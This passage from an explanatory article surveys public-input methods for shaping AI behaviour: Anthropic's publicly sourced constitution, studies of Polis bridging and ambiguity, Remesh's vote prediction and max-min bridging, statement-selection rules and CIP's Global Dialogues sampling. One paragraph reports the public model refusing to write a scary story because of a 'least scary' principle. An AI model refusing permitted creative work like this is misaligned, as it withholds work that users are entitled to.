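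The two models were about equally capable and helpful. Raters found Anthropic's version slightly more harmless, by 22 Elo points, which means it would win only about 53% of comparisons. The clearest difference was in a test of social stereotypes, where the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, especially on disability.

On political questions, the public model's answers matched Americans' opinions less well than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. So public input about how a model should behave did not produce a model with the public's opinions, and participants who asked for impartiality may well have preferred this result.

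None of these tests measured whether the model followed its 75 principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, still listed it as an open question. Individual answers suggest the principles had some influence. When asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the other model wrote one. The public constitution contains the principle "Choose the response that is least scary", though participants who wanted less frightening chatbots probably did not mean that they should refuse to write scary stories.

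#### Later use and the charge of majority rule

The voting page told participants that their rules would "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". The resulting model remained an experiment, but Anthropic later added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models and credited this research for it. In January 2026, Anthropic presented a new constitution for Claude (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic describes the document as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave, and says that its use in training grew out of the methods the company began using in 2023.

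*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the project as a step towards more democratic alignment but objects that it is a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose would govern everyone. This objection is only partly fair, because neither a bare majority nor the larger group alone could get a statement past the cut-off. But a minority that Polis did not identify as a group had no such protection, and the smaller group could block a principle but could not get one of its own adopted.

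### Whether shared statements are vague

Critics often object that bridging rewards statements so vague that everyone can read their own view into them. The public constitution seems to support this objection. One of its principles is to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", and others favor the response that is "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable".

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They measured a statement's ambiguity by how much people disagree about what it means in practice. Raters read concrete cases and judged whether the statement permits or prohibits each one. A case scores 0 if all raters give the same clear answer and 1 if they split evenly, and the statement's ambiguity is the average score over all cases.

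They applied this measure to four Polis conversations, the one about Uber and three from Austria's citizens' assembly on climate. For each statement, they compared its ambiguity with its level of agreement in the less favourable of the two groups. If vagueness helped to bridge divides, the more ambiguous statements should have had more agreement in that group. They found no stable link between ambiguity and agreement in any of the four conversations. In the Uber conversation, for example, both sides accepted the specific statement that drivers should have liability insurance.

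The evidence is useful but not strong. The raters were language models playing different people, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human scores in the one comparison made, which covered 20 rules about speech at universities. The analysis also did not account for other differences between statements, such as length.

The same study also included an experiment in which an AI system drafted statements for small groups in Britain. Fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous drafts, and more people slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed hardly changed. Polis has no button for strong agreement, so slight and strong agreement count the same. If people on Polis react the same way, a vague statement's score wouldn't fully reflect the enthusiasm it loses.

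Blandness is also different from ambiguity, and Dong and colleagues did not measure it. "The AI should not lie" is fairly clear, but it wins agreement because hardly anyone would argue for the opposite. In the Anthropic project, the question probably contributed to the blandness, since participants had to suggest general rules without seeing examples of a chatbot's behaviour. Huang and colleagues say that such examples might have helped people connect principles with results. The objection therefore seems to apply more to asking for abstract principles than to the consensus score.

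### A trial of different summaries

People may feel that a summary has missed what they care about most, even when its consensus statements are specific. Venkat tested this in a randomised trial, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (2024), which compared three ways of summarising a conversation in a short list of statements. The first was Polis's own summary, based on opinion groups. The second used social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining preferences, and aimed to cover all the participants' perspectives. The third used a theory of argumentation to ensure the statements within each perspective did not contradict one another.

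Gelauff reports that participants in a nationally representative sample felt better represented by the social-choice summary than by the one from Polis. This counts against relying on Polis's summary alone, especially when an organiser wants participants to accept the result as a fair account of their views. But feeling represented is only one test of a summary, and a company that needs a rule both camps can accept may still learn more from the consensus score, which measures support across camps.

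## Remesh: moderated dialogues with predicted votes

Remesh predicts each participant's missing votes individually, whereas Polis fills every empty cell for a statement with the same average vote. Remesh then reports how many people in each segment agree. A segment is a group of participants that the organiser defines in advance by a trait such as age, religion or political party.

### One round of a dialogue

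*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a Remesh dialogue as a back-and-forth between a moderator and a group. Konya works at Remesh. The moderator can send a text or video, a poll with fixed answers, or an open question. After an open question, participants write an answer, say whether they agree with a few of the other answers, and choose the answer they prefer from each pair they are shown. Remesh therefore collects both agreement votes, as Polis does, and choices between pairs, as All Our Ideas does. In the example with 100 people, it could record that 67 accept Y but only 29 prefer it to X.

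In a live session, everyone takes part at once, and each open question takes a few minutes. Participants then learn what share of the group agreed with their answer and see a selection of other answers. The moderator sees the main topics and the agreement in each segment and can change the next question if something unexpected comes up.

Participants can also join at different times. Each person then follows a fixed script and judges the answers of people who came earlier. This is easier to organise, but participants don't learn how the group voted, and the moderator loses most of the freedom to follow up. The last answers may also get very few votes, since hardly anyone joins after they are submitted.

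### Predicting the missing votes

If 1,000 people each write an answer and vote on 20 others, they cast 20,000 votes. A matrix with a row for each person and a column for each answer has a million cells, so 98% of it stays empty. Real dialogues are similarly sparse. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a Remesh dialogue about campus protests in which 309 people cast 6,066 votes on 1,020 statements, filling 1.9% of the matrix.

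Longer sessions would not solve the problem. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, imagine everyone on Earth writing one statement and then voting every ten seconds for a whole year, without sleep. They would fill 0.04% of the matrix. (The paper's authors include staff of both Remesh and CIP.)

Remesh fills the gaps with elicitation inference, which uses the votes people cast to predict how they would have voted on everything else. *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a model for this that combines the text of the statements with patterns in the votes. A language model first turns each statement into a list of numbers, so that statements with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then learns from the votes which features of these lists matter and builds a matching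 list for each participant. It predicts a vote by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the products and converting the sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives a 50% chance of agreement, and a sum of 2 gives about 88%.

The text helps most with new statements. If someone agreed that a chatbot should cite its sources, the model can predict that they will like an answer about linking to evidence, even if nobody has voted on that answer yet. From the votes, the model can learn patterns that it can't get from the text, for instance that people who want strict privacy rules also tend to want slower releases.

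Konya and Qiu's team found that the number of votes needed from each person stays constant as a dialogue grows. If this holds in practice, an organiser can add participants without asking anyone to cast more votes.

### When wrong predictions matter

Accuracy figures for such models are easy to misread. If 70% of all votes are agreements, always guessing "agree" would be correct 70% of the time, so a model that predicts 75% of votes correctly is only five points better. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure because it averages the share of agreements and the share of disagreements that a model predicts correctly, so always guessing "agree" scores 50%.

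A model with low accuracy can still give the right total if its errors cancel. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people agree with a statement, 300 disagree, and the model gets 250 of them wrong. If it predicts disagreement for 125 people who agree and agreement for 125 who disagree, it still reports 70% agreement. But if it gets a quarter of each group wrong, it misses 175 agreements and only 75 disagreements, and reported agreement falls to 60%.

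A correct total can also hide errors within segments. Lequeu and colleagues give an example with two groups, one that supports a first proposal and opposes a second, and one with the opposite views. A model that predicts 50% support for each proposal in each group is equally inaccurate for both. If the groups are the same size, it also gets both totals right, but its predictions don't show that the groups disagree.

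Prediction errors are a particular risk for small segments, because the model learns mostly from other people's votes. Only two of the ten members of camp B accept X. If the model has few votes from them and treats them like camp A, it may predict that all ten accept it. This error would raise overall agreement with X only from 82% to 90%, but agreement in camp B from 20% to 100%.

It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. Lequeu and colleagues tested several prediction methods, including a simplified version of Remesh's model, on 14 consultations from Polis, Remesh and Make.org, a French consultation platform where one of the researchers works. They hid some of the votes and compared them with the methods' predictions. Methods that predicted votes more accurately were not much better at preserving the approval rates of statements or groups. In the three consultations with suitable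 demographic data, even the best method on this measure got the approval rate of the worst-affected group wrong by about 22 percentage points on average. Models of Remesh's type offered the best overall compromise, but Lequeu and colleagues consider none of the methods good enough for democratic use.

The 22-point figure probably overstates the error in a whole segment. Two of the three consultations were Remesh dialogues with less than one hidden vote per statement on average. When a group has only a handful of hidden votes, one wrong prediction greatly changes its approval rate, and errors have little chance to cancel out. The researchers also rounded every prediction to "agree" or "disagree". If everyone in a segment has a 60% chance of agreeing, rounding gives 100% agreement, while averaging the chances gives 60%.

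The test still gives organisers a good reason to ask for more votes per person. Lequeu and colleagues report that the earlier work on Remesh's model found no gain in accuracy beyond five votes each. In their own test, balanced accuracy and the estimates of groups' approval rates kept improving with more votes.

Remesh tells its customers that its "percent agree" score is an estimate, but they also need a margin of error. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) lists margins of error as an unsolved problem for results that include predicted votes. Without one, a reader who sees 64% agreement in one segment and 58% in another can't easily tell whether the difference is real.

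### The lowest agreement in any segment

To find bridging statements on Remesh, Konya and Schirch's team use max-min bridging agreement. A statement's score is the lowest agreement it gets in any segment, and the statement with the highest such score wins. If a is the share of a segment that agrees, the score is

min(a in segment 1, a in segment 2, …, a in segment N)

The result depends on how the organiser defines the segments. The organiser might know who belongs to camps A and B and use the camps as segments, or might have only two age groups of 50 people each, with the camps evenly mixed in both.

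| Segments | Agreement with X | Agreement with Y | Score of X | Score of Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camps A and B | 0.89 and 0.20 | 0.67 and 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.67 | Y |
| Younger and older | 0.82 and 0.82 | about 0.67 in both | 0.82 | about 0.67 | X |

Everyone's opinions are the same in both rows. When age is unrelated to a disagreement, the lowest agreement in any age group is close to the overall agreement, so the majority's favourite wins. Polis avoids this problem by grouping people according to their votes. Remesh's segments are easier to explain, and an organiser worried about a particular minority can make sure its agreement is measured separately, if they think of it beforehand.

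Adding segments can cover more divisions, but it also gives chance a larger effect on the lowest figure. If 20 separate segments of 100 people each had a true agreement of 70%, the lowest measured figure would be about 61% on average. Prediction errors make this worse, because an estimate that is too low for just one segment can reduce a statement's lowest figure.

Konya and Schirch's team acknowledge that their score ignores the size of segments and depends entirely on the least favourable one. They propose a more flexible score, an average of agreement across segments in which each segment has the weight

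s^β × e^(−α(a − b))

Here s is the segment's share of the population, a is its agreement, and b is the lowest agreement in any segment. With α = 0 and β = 1, the formula gives overall agreement, and X beats Y by 0.82 to 0.67. With both set to 0, each segment counts equally, and Y wins by 0.68 to 0.54. With a very large α, the score is in effect the lowest agreement in any segment, and Y wins by 0.67 to 0.20. The formula makes the trade-off between majority and minority explicit, but somebody still has to choose α and β.

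### Checking the result with a final vote

An organiser can use predictions to find promising statements and then let everyone vote on a short list. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team again led by Konya of Remesh did this with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024. The team worried that a wrong prediction for a small subgroup could exclude a good statement, so they also used a second method, which finds the main line of disagreement from the votes. A language model then merged and reworded the selected statements, and people from each side reviewed them. In the final vote, every participant voted on every statement, so no predictions were needed. All five demands to world leaders won at least 90% agreement in each of three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians with Israeli citizenship, and Palestinians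 living in Gaza or the West Bank. The roughly 120 participants all worked for peace already, so the result is weak evidence of what the wider populations think.

The 2023 project had applied a similar process to AI, with support from an OpenAI programme. GPT-4 turned answers with high max-min agreement into draft rules for how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, wars and vaccines. Experts and a second group of participants revised the rules, and about 1,000 Americans then voted on each set. Overall support for the sets ranged from 75% to 81%, and support in each set's least supportive segment ranged from 70% to 75%. Each set took about two weeks and cost around $10,000. These figures are more convincing than predicted scores because people had read the final rules and voted on them directly.

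Konya and Schirch's team also checked whether taking part changed people's views. After the first two dialogues on each topic, more participants said that the public had useful insights for guiding AI assistants than before. Support for a policy also rose after participants evaluated its clauses one by one. This is some evidence that participants reconsider their views during a session, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell whether they were reflecting or trying to please the organiser.

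### Comparing rules for choosing statements

A report usually has room for only a few statements, and max-min agreement is one way to choose them. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared it with other rules on public Remesh data in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*. All three work at Sciences Po in Paris, not at Remesh or CIP. They used six questions about protests, each with 105 to 307 American participants and about as many answers.

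Some of their rules aim to represent opinions proportionally. Suppose a report has room for three statements from a dialogue with 300 people, or one for every 100. If at least 100 people all accept the same statement, the basic rule requires the list to include something that at least one of them accepts. This guarantee is weak. If 200 people like one set of statements and the other 100 like another, a list with one statement for the 200 and two for the 100 still passes. A stricter version therefore requires each statement on the list to represent an equal number of people. Hafid and colleagues added a preference for statements that differ from each other.

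They judged each list by how many people accepted nothing on it, both overall and in the median political group. They also measured whether it contained a statement that all political groups accepted, how much of the range of opinion it covered, and how repetitive it was. The rules differed most on the two questions where more than 20% of participants accepted nothing on a random list of five statements.

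| Rule | What it looks for | Typical result on divisive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Statements that most people accept | Left out as many people as a random list, or more |
| Bridging | High agreement in the least favourable political group | Highest consensus, but left out more people than the proportional rules |
| Diversity | Statements that cover the range of opinion | Best coverage and least repetition, with no guarantee for large groups |
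| Proportional with diversity | An equal share of people for each statement, with little repetition | Left out the fewest people when the list had two or three statements |

No rule was best on every criterion. Popularity did badly because the most popular statements often appeal to the same people, so a second one adds little. Bridging seems better for a company that needs one rule everybody can accept, and a proportional rule seems better for a report on what the public thinks. The earlier trial of Polis summaries supports using a proportional rule for such reports, because participants felt better represented by a summary from social choice theory.

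The researchers' own rule did best on short lists, and their main results depend on Remesh's predicted votes. They repeated the comparison with complete votes from 174 groups of five people in Britain and found similar advantages for the proportional rules. That data had no political groups, so they could not check their bridging results in the same way.

### Global Dialogues: method and results

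CIP runs its Global Dialogues on Remesh and recruits participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. Prolific says it selects 1,000 people by region, population size and demographics, and also balances them by sex and country where it has many participants. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) gives the size of the first seven rounds, and CIP lists the eighth on its website.

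| Round | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,280 | about 60 |
| 2 | 1,105 | about 55 |
| 3 | 971 | 63 |
| 4 | 1,050 | 57 |
| 5 | 1,057 | about 60 |
| 6 | 1,037 | about 60 |
| 7 | 1,022 | 65 |
| 8 | 904 | |
| 9 | 1,103 | 69 |

The first seven rounds had about 7,500 participants in total. CIP reported 10,000 for 2025 alone, so its annual review may also count people from other projects.

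Besides the recurring questions, scenarios and partners' questions, CIP offers to devote a whole dialogue to one decision or topic. Its suggested topics are human-AI relationships, AI and faith, and ideas of AI safety in the Global South.

CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* brings together a year of answers and reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. 55% trust chatbots, but about 34% trust the companies that make them. 28% expect AI to make good jobs easier to find, while 55% expect it to make them harder to find. About two thirds use AI for emotional support at least once a month.

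These look like answers to fixed questions, which don't require predicted votes. If so, the problems with elicitation inference hardly affect CIP's best-known figures, and the main doubt is whether the participants resemble the rest of the world.

### Who is missing from the sample

CIP calls its participants "a representative sample of the globe", but *The Global Representativeness Index* describes the recruitment as online purposive sampling, in which the organisers choose whom to include instead of drawing people at random from the population.

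Hadfield and Konya (2025) created the index to measure how closely a sample matches the world's population. Hadfield works at CIP and Konya at Remesh, so the organisers are checking their own sample. The index is

1 − ½ × the sum of |sample share − population share|

over all groups. If 60% of a sample are men and half the population are, the index is 0.9. The Global Dialogues score above 0.97 for gender and about 0.83 for continents. For combinations of country, gender and age, the average is only 0.34, so about two thirds of the sample would have to be in different groups to match the world. Part of this is unavoidable, because even a perfect random sample of 1,000 people could not fill so many combinations in the right proportions. But it means that CIP's figures for a particular group in a particular country may come from very few people.

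Weighting the answers can correct each group's share, but it makes the results less precise. If a group makes up 10% of the world and 1% of the sample, each of its members has to count ten times. In a round of 1,000 people, ten participants would then represent a tenth of humanity. CIP warns that this also multiplies the noise in their answers by ten, and recommends reporting the loss of precision alongside the index.

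Weighting also can't add people who never had a chance to take part. An online panel leaves out people who lack internet access or are uncomfortable using it, and it attracts people who like doing studies for money, who may well use AI more than their neighbours. Konya and Schirch's team saw a similar problem in their American samples from Prolific. Although they balanced the samples against the census, Hispanic people made up 7% of participants and 19% of the population, and participants were more excited about AI than Americans in general. This problem seems especially likely to affect the finding on emotional support, which depends directly on how much people use AI. The gap between trust in chatbots and trust in AI companies is probably less affected, because the same people answered both questions, though keen users may trust chatbots more than others do.

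### Open data and its uses

In 2025, CIP ran the *Global Dialogues Challenge*, a competition for projects that used the answers, in which it promised to keep the dataset open for anyone to build on. OpenAI hosted an event with CIP to announce the winners, and the judges included an OpenAI researcher, the head of the Mozilla Foundation, and Audrey Tang. CIP also uses the answers to build tests of AI models, which Agnew says can show which communities a model misrepresents.

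Documented effects on decisions are harder to find. CIP's call for partners lists OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute as committed audiences for the earlier alignment assemblies, not for the Global Dialogues. Neither this call nor the 2025 index names a laboratory or government that has changed a decision because of a Global Dialogue.
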